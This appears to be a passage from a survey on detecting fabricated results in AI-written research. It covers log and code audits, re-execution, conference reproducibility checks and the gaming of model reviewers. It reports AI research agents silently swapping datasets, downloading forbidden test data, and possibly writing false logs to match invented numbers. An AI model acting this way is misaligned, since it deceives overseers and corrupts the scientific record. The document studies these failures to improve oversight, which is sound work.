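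When a paper doesn't contradict itself, a reviewer can still ask whether its results are plausible. A gain may be too large for such a small change to the method, or the results too regular for a noisy experiment. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but real research sometimes produces surprising results, and invented results can be modest. Reviewers who are more easily suspicious will catch more inventions but also suspect more honest authors. For example, when o3 didn't have to write a review, it caught nearly all the invented papers but flagged 84% of the real ones.

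A better model could judge plausibility more accurately, for instance by knowing what gains similar methods usually achieve. It still could not tell whether an experiment was run if the manuscript would be the same either way. None of the planted-error tests with GPT-5.5 included papers whose results were invented throughout, so its success with contradictions does not show how it would have done on BadScientist's 100 papers.

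## Experiments that give the checker code, logs or an audit tool

A fabricated result that fits the rest of a paper may still conflict with the code or logs behind it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much those records help a checker. They had a language model look for four faults in research projects run by AI systems, given either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

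### The same projects with and without their records

The projects came from The AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, another system that automates research from literature review to report. Both systems worked on an artificial task: finding the hidden rule that determines which strings of coloured shapes to accept. For each fault, Luo and colleagues collected 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, so guessing would be right about half the time. The checker was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, with instructions for recognising each fault.

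In each cell, the first figure is for the paper alone and the second is for the paper with logs and code:

| Fault | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice: testing on easy or unrepresentative datasets | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Data leakage: letting test data into training | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Metric misuse: reporting the measure that flatters the method | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
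| Selection after the fact: trying several variants on the test data and reporting only the best | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

With only the paper, the checker flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its flags were hardly informative. The faults arose while the systems were running experiments, and the papers often left out what happened at that stage. In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% accuracy on test data in which the experimenters had secretly made 30% of the labels wrong, which limits an honest method to about 70%. The code showed that the system had tested on only part of the data. In another run, it generated its own dataset, and the reason recorded in the logs was faster prototyping. Neither paper disclosed what the system had done. The AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three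 runs with wrong labels, but a reader who did not know about the labels had no reason to think this impossible.

Those replaced datasets count as fabrications here because the number comes from a different dataset than the one the paper describes. The four faults in the table mostly involve real numbers from flawed or selective experiments, so the accuracy figures are only indirect evidence about fabricated results.

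The design may also partly explain why checkers failed when they had only the paper. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the paper. If it stayed the same, nobody could have found the leak by reading it.

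The planted faults also had the largest accuracy gains from logs and code, 34.5 points for leakage and 24.5 for metric misuse. Benchmark choice and selection, which apparently arose without being planted, gained 15.0 and 16.5 points. These smaller gains are probably the better guide to real papers, since a leak inserted by hand may be easier to spot than one that arises naturally. They are also less certain than reported. Luo and colleagues give p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four faults, but for benchmark choice, accuracies of 57.5% and 72.5% on 200 projects each give a p-value of about 0.002, and the figures for selection give about 0.001. Both differences are still significant after correcting for four comparisons.

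Luo and colleagues credit the logs with exposing benchmark choice, metric misuse and selection, and the code with exposing leakage. This makes sense because logs record the options a system tried and dropped, while code shows how it split the data. But the checker always received both or neither, so the experiment didn't test which of the two helped expose each fault.

Logs are most clearly useful for detecting when a system has chosen a project by its test score. In a separate test, the team gave The AI Scientist-v2 five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system chose that candidate 49% of the time, up from 0% with the original scores. A paper about the chosen project would not mention the other four, and the final code might not include any trace of them.

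Even with all the records, the checker flagged 30% of sound projects. If one project in five had a given fault, about 40% of the checker's flags would be correct, compared with 21% when it saw only the paper. (Both percentages are calculated from the overall rates.) A stronger model might do better on leakage, because whether it occurred is a matter of fact. But people can reasonably disagree about which datasets are representative, so a stronger model might not do better on benchmark choice, where the checker still flagged 42% of sound projects.

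### Logs that an auditor can search

A long research project can leave tens of thousands of lines of code and even longer logs, so an auditor may have the evidence and still not find it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the same auditor different records. Their research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, saves a checkpoint after every step with the step's instructions, its results and the state of the project. The system also keeps every version of the code.

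The team gave the same astronomy task, classifying stars of varying brightness, to DiscoveryAgent, another research system called Kosmos and a general coding agent. The team took 50 claims from each system's final report and falsified 25 of them, for example by inflating an effect, changing a sample size or deleting a caveat. It did this five times per system with different selections of claims. An auditor running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had to label each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, using the files the system had left behind.

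Queen and colleagues scored the auditor by F1, which combines the share of false claims it caught with the share of its flags that were correct, up to a maximum of 1. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and lower with those of Kosmos and the coding agent. Without any records, it scored 0.268 on DiscoveryAgent's reports, 0.135 on Kosmos's and 0.315 on the coding agent's.

An auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.667, because half of the claims were false. The auditor probably scored low without records because it avoided the label "misrepresented" when it had nothing to check a claim against, as a careful reviewer would. The low scores therefore don't mean that it was systematically fooled.

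Some audits of the other systems' records missed errors because the evidence was present but hard to use. One falsified Kosmos claim gave the share of stars observed in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Three of six audits missed it because the obvious summary only pointed to another file that held the true value. In the coding agent's report, the team had deleted a warning that the agent used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered over several experiments.

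One reason for caution is that the team was testing its own record format against its competitors', although it did check that the false claims in DiscoveryAgent's reports weren't simply easier to catch. The test also covers only one kind of fault. The team changed the reports but not the records, so the truth was always in the files.

Good records also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent downloaded held-out test data despite instructions to avoid it. An audit agent, a language model with access to all the checkpoints, traced the download to a specific round of work. The team returned to the checkpoint before that round, blocked the source and reran the project from there.

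### Eight researchers with one hour each

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps people. They had DiscoveryAgent's protein project written up as a research paper and used a language model to plant errors that misrepresented the code or logs. They removed errors that were obvious or that nobody could find in the time available, which left 36. Eight machine-learning researchers, randomly split into two groups of four, reviewed the paper with access to the code. One group also had the checkpoints and could question an audit agent, while the other could search the code by keyword but could not use AI tools.

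| Per person, on average | Paper and code | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found, out of 36 | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The researchers had one hour and kept track of it themselves, so the study can't show whether the audit agent saved time.

The most useful result may be that the four specialists given only the code, with an hour each, found just one planted error between them. A venue that only asks authors to upload code and reviewers to look at it should not expect to catch many errors. The audit agent helped, but its users still missed about 90% of the errors.

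An experiment with eight people can establish very little beyond that. There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two groups of four, so the lowest p-value a two-sided rank test could give is 2/70, or about 0.03, even if everyone with an audit agent did better than everyone without one. The abstract's claim that audit agents help people find 14 times as many valid errors depends on the single error found by the group without agents. If that group had found two, the ratio would have been seven.

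The study also couldn't separate the effect of the checkpoints from that of AI help, because one group had both and the other had neither. A third group with the code and an ordinary coding assistant would have shown how much of the benefit came from the checkpoints. Queen and colleagues call the study preliminary.

False alarms are hard to judge here too. No planted error matched 19 of the audit group's 33 reported problems or 20 of the other group's 21, but some of these may have been real faults in an AI-written paper. The audit agent itself was wrong about at least one suspected inconsistency, and withdrew the claim after a researcher pointed to a figure that explained it.

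### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI agents' papers were real but misattributed. For example, a paper might report a test accuracy of 0.81 when the results folder lists 0.81 as the validation accuracy of an earlier model. Anyone who searches the folder for the number will find it and may conclude that the claim is sound. A program that only checks whether a value appears in the files accepted 87–95% of such misattributed numbers.

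To do better, a checker has to establish which run a number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It also tries slightly different numbers as decoys, because a match is weak evidence if a made-up number would have matched just as well. The program certified 85 of the claims it checked, and human annotators agreed that it had found the right source for 78 of them (92%).

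However, it certified less than a quarter of all claims. Annotators found that most of the remaining claims were also traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. An editor who treated every uncertified number as false would therefore be wrong about most of them. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the sound claims but also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

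Here the checker needs a results file or log that lists the experiment, dataset, metric and run that produced each value. The code alone isn't enough, because it may calculate both the right number and the wrong one without showing the value of either. Rerunning the code would produce the right number for comparison, but checking a labelled log, if one exists, is much less work.

### When the log agrees with the invention

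Authors could make this check easier by stating the source of every number. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) studies a system in which each number in a report carries a note with the file and line it came from, and a program checks that the number matches its source. A language model from a different company than the model that wrote the work then reads the same files and decides whether anything should block the report. Dong fixed the hypotheses and stopping rules before the first run of each study that used a model.

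For the study of reported results, Dong used 74 programs that solved small scientific problems correctly. Each came packaged with its inputs, a log, a results file and a short report. Each package also had a copy with one planted fault. In 49 copies the files were inconsistent, for example because the report had two digits swapped or gave the value from another test case. In the other 25, the log, the results file and the report all had the same wrong number, which was a thousand times too large, a thousand times too small, or 5% off.

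The program that matched numbers to their sources caught all 49 disagreements but none of the 25 consistent fabrications, because every number in those 25 packages matched its source. Looking for contradictions within a manuscript also misses consistent fabrications, and adding a log helps only if the log is true.

An AI system that writes its own log can write a false one, and Luo and colleagues changed logs by hand when they planted leaks. A log is therefore better evidence if software outside the AI system's control records it, though neither study tested how much this would help.

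The language model flagged 23 of the 25 consistent fabrications, usually by reading the code and working out the answer. For instance, it found that a measure of the difference between two distributions should be 1, where the report gave 1,000. In two of the 23 cases its own calculation was wrong, so it was right only by luck. All these programs returned a single number or a short list. No reader could work out from the code what accuracy a neural network reaches after three days of training.

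### What running the code adds

Re-execution doesn't depend on the log. Dong ran the programs again and compared the output with the reports, which exposed 70 of the 74 faults, including consistent fabrications. The other four were changes to values so close to zero that the comparison treated the original and changed values as equal. There were no false alarms, but only because Dong had excluded any sound package whose program didn't reproduce the reported value.

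This worked because the programs were genuine and only the records were false. In submission 220 at Agents4Science, the program itself was false, so running it would have reproduced the fabricated success rate. A checker therefore needs to run the code to find false logs and also read it to find false programs.

Real research code is also much harder to run than these small programs. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated evaluator for research on how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They applied it to 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. One of the evaluator's agents repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the expected answer, and another compares the results.

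More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. The causes were often ordinary mistakes, such as missing software packages or code that handled a model's internals incorrectly, and they also affected human-written projects. Code that doesn't run is therefore weak evidence of fabricated results.

In one of the more informative failures, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its account of how a model predicts acronyms. All three repetitions gave a different value, 0.72 in the published example. The mismatch revealed that the agent had calculated its figure on only some of the data, which readers needed to know. The original figure was real, and the repeated one was even more favourable.

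Human experts worked through the same checklists and ran the code, spending an average of 2.2 hours per project. They found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, the experts caught 63% of the known failures and the evaluator caught 86%. That is the most favourable reading for the evaluator, because only one expert examined each project and all three experts were among the study's authors. They rated the evaluator's judgments above 4.7 out of 5, but they could see its reasoning when they did so.

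Bai and colleagues also tested two versions of the evaluator with less access, one that saw only the report and one that could read the code but not run it. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, down from above 80% with full access. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the checklist asks whether the code runs and neither version could run it. But both tended to mark an item as failed when they couldn't check it, which pushed their agreement below the 50% expected from random answers on a checklist with two possible answers. FabScore's rule against treating missing evidence as fabrication guards against the same mistake.

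### Altered data

Reading or running the code doesn't help if the data were false before the analysis began. Dong sampled 280 small tables from four public datasets, on concrete, aircraft noise, power plants and superconductors, and planted a fault in 140 of them. A program written from the datasets' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables, a language model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112.

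The program caught duplicated rows and impossible negative values, which the model often missed, but the model caught some swapped columns and mixed-up units that the program's rules did not cover. In one table, the model flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differ by 135 picometres.

Neither caught any of the 20 tables in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted among 30% of the rows. Every number in those tables was a real measurement in the right column and units, but the shuffled values belonged to other samples. Code run on such a table would give the same result every time. The obvious way to find the fault is to compare the table with the original data.

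### How often auditors flag sound work

These tests put few sound papers at risk of a false accusation, but they do show how an auditor's false alarms vary. Dong used the same model auditor for several kinds of material and counted an item as flagged if any of its repeated readings raised a blocking objection:

| Material | Readings | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
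| General programming problems | 8 | 30.0% of 110 | 16.0% of 150 |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the stated task | 8 | 87.7% of 81 | 68.7% of 150 |
| The same scientific code, with one step as the stated task | 8 | 72.8% of 81 | 36.0% of 150 |
| Reported results with logs and code | 4 | 97% of 74 | 16% of 74 |
| Data tables | 4 | 46.4% of 140 | 2.9% of 140 |

(The 97% includes the 49 disagreements that the matching program had already pointed out to the model.)

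The two rows on scientific code cover the same programs. Each program solved one step of a larger problem, and under the first task description the auditor often flagged the rest as missing. Changing the description removed almost half of the flags on sound code. An auditor that compares a paper with its code could make a similar mistake if the authors upload only part of the project, or if the paper describes more than the files are meant to cover.

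Repeated readings find more faults but also raise more false alarms. With one reading of the scientific code, the auditor flagged 61.7% of faulty programs and 19.8% of sound ones. If one program in five were faulty, 44% of the auditor's flags would be correct after one reading and 34% after eight, so an editor with little time would do better with a single reading.

For code, "sound" means only that the program passed the available tests. In the study of reported results, a model reviewed all 12 flags on sound reports and judged eight correct. In several packages, for example, Dong had accidentally included a false statement about where the program's inputs came from. That left four of the 74 sound reports (5%) with a baseless flag.

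The choice of model also matters. A second model, the one that had written the code, flagged 67 of the 140 sound data tables. For at least 48 of these, it made a claim that the file plainly contradicts, such as a wrong number of rows. The main weakness of all these figures is that models, not humans, judged whether each flag was justified.

### The least evidence that exposes each kind

The columns below are ordered from the evidence reviewers already have to the evidence that is hardest to get, and each row stops at the first kind that reliably exposes the fabrication. Cells marked E are based on an experiment or an audit of real papers, including those in earlier sections, and cells marked R are based on reasoning.

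| Kind of fabrication | Manuscript | Code | Execution log | Re-execution | Original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number that conflicts with the rest of the paper | Often (E) | – | – | – | – |
| Constant or random number in place of a measurement | Rarely (E) | Yes (E) | – | – | – |
| Different data from the data in the paper | Sometimes (E) | Yes (E) | – | – | – |
| Experiment described but never run | Rarely (E) | Raises suspicion (E) | Yes, if it covers every run (R) | – | – |
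| Result changed while writing the paper | Rarely (E) | No (R) | Yes, if well organised (E) | – | – |
| Real number from the wrong experiment | Rarely (R) | No (R) | Yes, if it labels each value (E) | – | – |
| False number written into the log, results file and paper alike | No (R) | Only for small calculations (E) | No (E) | Yes (E) | – |
| Plausible data altered or invented before the analysis | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | No (R) | Yes, if the original is genuine (R) |

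## Code checks tried inside real peer review

In the experiments with code and logs, the researchers already had the files and faced no publication deadline. A conference has to get the files from authors, check them in time and settle disagreements over the findings. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the conference STAI-X 2026 tried this with 36 accepted papers before publishing them, and what resulted.

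### An audit that asks the authors

Authors first filled in a checklist with one row for each figure or table of experimental results. Each row gave the script and command that produced the result, the expected output and running time, and how far a new run could differ from the paper. They also declared whether their files could reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explained any gap.

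An AI agent then finds the code behind each result, compares it with the paper and runs what it can in 30 minutes. A second agent reviews the evidence and decides whether the authors need to do anything. If they have declared that they can release only a demonstration because their data are confidential, the second agent doesn't request the rest. If the checklist lists a script that isn't in the files, the agent drafts a request for it.

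Human reviewers approve each request before the authors see it. The authors reply with an explanation or new files, the agent checks again, and the reviewers decide whether to close the request. STAI-X would not publish a paper with an open request.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the process with a made-up case. A paper reports errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, but the script returns 0.64 and 0.36. The author explains that the script left out a square root, and the corrected script returns the published values. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, both published values would probably have counted as fabricated before the author replied.

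The real audit covered 74 figures and 59 tables:

| Did the agent's run produce new output? | Results | Requests to authors |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48 | 3 |
| No | 85 | 17 |
| Total | 133 | 20 |

The 20 requests covered ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, nine of them for a single paper, and the rest were about faulty code, failed runs or missing data. All ten author teams reported updating their code, and two also revised their manuscripts.

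The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests. The agent had run the code successfully for nine and recommended closing them. For another six, it had confirmed only that the missing code had arrived, because time limits or missing inputs still prevented full reproduction. It recommended keeping the other five open. The reviewers closed three of these after further explanation and two without hearing from the authors again, in one case because the "missing" calculation was elsewhere in the files. Some of the results behind closed requests have therefore never been fully reproduced.

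### Why this doesn't measure detection of fabrication

All of these papers had passed review, but more than a quarter had gaps or faults in their files that the authors could fix. Dong and colleagues do not describe the papers as AI-authored. Incomplete code, like code that doesn't run, seems to be common in ordinary research.

The audit can't show how well such a check detects fabrication, because nobody planted false results or independently established which results were false. The record could look the same whether none of the 36 papers contained fabricated results or the agent had missed ten of them.

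How requests were closed also matters. Confirming that a missing script now exists would not expose an author who invented a result and wrote the script after receiving the request. For one paper, a reviewer accepted a figure of running times redrawn from the authors' own measurements, although no one had repeated all of the measurements.

The checklist can also steer the agent away from a problem. Dong and colleagues re-audited the ten papers with requests, three times with the authors' answers and three times with a blank checklist. The agent called for action in 58% of its assessments with the answers and in 72% without them. Some of that difference is legitimate, since the answers explain real limitations. But one checklist pointed to a script that assembles a table from saved results, and all three runs with the answers followed it and did not examine the experiments. Without the answers,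 one run traced the numbers further back and found that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the paper's. A dishonest author could use the checklist to point the agent to a file of invented numbers.

### What larger conferences require

STAI-X could hold back a paper over missing code. Larger conferences mostly encourage authors to submit it. NeurIPS (2026) asks for training and evaluation code in its main-track handbook but does not require it, and ICLR lets authors add source code to the supplementary material. ICML encourages code and considers its availability when deciding on papers. At ACM CAIS, a newer meeting on AI agents, authors can volunteer accepted papers for a separate check of code and data (*Artifact Evaluation*).

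| Venue | Mandatory | Encouraged or optional |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, main track | A checklist on reproducibility and ethics | Code and data |
| NeurIPS, Evaluations and Datasets track | Code, if the main contribution is a reusable program; otherwise code or a written reason for leaving it out | Code for analytical papers |
| ICML | Confirmation that the paper follows the code of conduct | Code |
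| ICLR | Disclosure of AI use | Code and a reproducibility statement |
| ACM CAIS | – | A code check after acceptance |

Even in its track for papers on reproducibility, NeurIPS strongly recommends sharing code but does not require it. Its main-track guidelines on what a code submission should contain do not mention execution logs.

Reviewers are even less obliged to look at code than authors are to supply it. NeurIPS tells main-track reviewers that they need not read the supplementary material. It also warns them that submitted code may be unsafe and recommends running it only in an isolated environment, which takes time to set up. Reviewers can rate themselves "fairly confident", the middle of the confidence scale, without having checked the details carefully. Only the Evaluations and Datasets track is stricter. For papers that present a program, NeurIPS has reviewers verify that the link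 works and the code is executable. It isn't clear from these rules how many reviewers open the code anyway.

In the reply stage at NeurIPS, authors may report new results but may not upload files, and they can send a link to code only if a reviewer asks for it. A reviewer who requests another experiment may therefore get a number without code or data to support it. This matters for AI-authored papers because Miyai and colleagues found that criticism of missing ablations prompted their system to invent some.

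ICLR requires the most disclosure. Authors must describe their use of AI in a dedicated section of the paper and answer questions about it in the submission form. Its 2026 policy also prohibits fabricated data and misrepresented results, with desk rejection as a possible penalty. NeurIPS requires authors to describe AI agents and language models only if they are an important, original or unusual part of the method. It does not allow AI systems as authors, so an AI-authored paper can be submitted only under human names.

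### Should AI-authored papers come with logs and code?

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require and audit the generated code and full research logs for any research that AI systems carry out autonomously. They recommend this because, in their experiment, the same checker became much more accurate once it had these files. The requirement is also easier for AI systems to meet than for human teams, since software can record every command an AI system runs.

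The most obvious objection to code checks is the time and resources they take. The STAI-X agent lacked the time or resources to reproduce 68 of the 133 results in full. Human checks are also laborious, which is why software engineering venues, where code checks are standard, do them once and only for some papers, as Baek and Pradel (2026) point out in *Artisan*. But an audit doesn't have to rerun everything. The STAI-X agent found problems worth raising in six of the 68 results it could not fully reproduce, and reading the script was enough to expose the fabrication in submission 220. Dong and colleagues report that at another conference, MLSys 2026, an agent read the authors' training logs for some papers instead of repeating the training.

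Results from private data are harder to check, because patient records can't go to a conference and logs may contain parts of them. STAI-X accepted demonstrations on artificial data if they were declared as such, but these show only that the code runs, not that anyone obtained the published result. It would be better to run the check where the data are held. For instance, a hospital could run the authors' code itself and send only the output. The Evaluations and Datasets track at NeurIPS already allows restricted access to sensitive datasets. If only the authors may use the data, though, nobody else can check the result, and the conference could at most mark it as unchecked.

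Judging by STAI-X, many submissions would have incomplete files, and rejecting them all would punish many honest authors. Asking authors for the missing parts worked well at STAI-X. A conference could require the logs with the paper and compare any late code with them, to guard against scripts written after the request.

That only helps if the logs are genuine, since an AI system that can edit its own log can make it match an invented result. The best protection is to have software outside the system's control keep the log, for example at the company that supplies the computing. A conference could also rerun a few randomly chosen results. If ten of a paper's 30 results had false logs, rerunning five would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Someone would still have to read the code to catch scripts like the one in submission 220.

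False alarms are probably the most serious difficulty. In a challenge run by Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, 1,221 participants used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 accepted ICML papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that an automated judge classed at least one claim as falsified or contested in 23% of the papers. But in 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers withdrew one claim that a paper was wrong, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. Their own agent was also inconsistent, calling for action on 22, 25 and 21 of the same 39 results in its three repeat audits with completed checklists.

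The STAI-X procedure limits the harm from false alarms. Each request is a question in a private file store, so a false alarm requires a reply from the authors but doesn't damage their reputation. This is a good solution, provided that somebody reads the replies before the publication deadline. Human approval of the requests may have added little protection. The agent judged that 20 results needed action and the authors received 20 requests, so the reviewers apparently approved all of them.

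The rule also depends on authors admitting that an AI system did the work. Luo and colleagues warn that some researchers now have an incentive to flood conferences with AI-generated papers under their own names. Those researchers would have good reason to hide the AI's role. A conference could remove that reason by asking for the same files from everyone who reports computational results, but this would also burden human authors.

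### Model reviewers as a first screen

Large conferences would struggle to follow up the same share of papers as STAI-X. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR 2026 had 19,490 papers under review. At the STAI-X rate, human reviewers would have to follow up about 5,400 of them. This shortage of human time is the main argument for letting model reviewers decide which papers deserve human attention, as Agents4Science did.

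Supporters can also point to a trial at AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, which supplied model reviews alongside human ones. In a survey, participants preferred the model reviews on six of nine criteria, including the detection of technical errors, but found them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too, since two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same papers.

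Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews because they fail two minimum conditions: model reviewers must preserve the variety of opinion among human experts, and authors must not be able to raise a paper's score without improving the science.

In a test of how varied their reviews were, the reviewer agents from Agents4Science reviewed 60 ICLR papers. Two model reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, against 0.811 for two human reviews (1 would mean a perfect match). Model reviewers also reused stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Using three model reviewers adds little over using one if all three overlook the same faults.

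However, the similarity measure reflects wording as well as content, so similar reviews may still miss different faults. Among the real ICLR reviews, those written entirely by AI were only slightly more alike from paper to paper than the rest (0.486 against 0.467). In Litvak's test, different systems missed different planted errors.

The evidence on gaming is more worrying. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper's source text and its AI review, and had it rewrite the paper without any new experiments. This cost about 25 cents per paper and raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, and the more substantial ones mostly added interpretations the results did not support. A gain of 0.45 would only affect papers near a cutoff, but a first screen relies on a cutoff, so a screen based on these scores would favour authors who add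 unsupported claims.

They also compared how well human and model scores predicted ICLR's decisions. An accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher average model score 71% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence for human scores than it looks, because the people making the decisions had read the human reviews. Human reviews also outnumbered AI-generated ones almost four to one overall, so the human averages probably often combined more scores. Neither percentage measures whether a reviewer noticed a fabricated result.

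Baumann and colleagues accept that human reviewers are biased and inconsistent, but argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while models trained on similar data tend to make the same ones. An author who finds a way to impress one human reviewer also can't count on it working with the next.

The two sides disagree less about narrow tasks. Baumann and colleagues think AI may be suitable where people can quickly verify its output, as with formatting errors or invented references. A code audit that points to the line where someone typed in a success rate can arguably be verified this way, whereas an overall score from 1 to 6 cannot. ICML's *LLM Policy* is also meant to keep human assessment central. Under the more permissive of its two options, reviewers may use a language model to understand a paper but not to ask about its strengths and weaknesses, according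 to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* (2026).

Baumann and colleagues want conferences to test any AI tool against manipulation, including automatic rewriting, before it influences decisions. They also ask for validated accuracy with an acceptable false-positive rate, and for organisers to publish the instructions and model versions. They call the false-positive rates of up to 35% reported for current error-detection tools unacceptable, but do not name a limit. They say that even if a tool passed, the research community would still have to decide who is accountable for its mistakes.

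Supporters have mostly relied on agreement with human scores and on user surveys. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) separates the quality of a whole review, the correctness of its criticisms and its effect on the people who receive it. A preference survey like AAAI's measures only how good a review seems. To defend a first screen, supporters would need evidence on whether its criticisms are correct, including how many sound papers it rejects before a human sees them.

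Baumann and colleagues approve of two trials under way in 2026. NeurIPS randomly assigns reviewers to work without a language model, with free use of one, or with structured help, and senior reviewers judge the reviews without knowing how each was produced. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, shows authors model reviews only after they have replied to the human ones, then asks how accurate and relevant the model reviews were. Both trials could show whether AI help produces better reviews, but neither is designed to test whether reviews catch fabricated results. The senior reviewers at NeurIPS won't know which results are real, and an EMNLP author who invented a number is unlikely to report that the model was right to question it.
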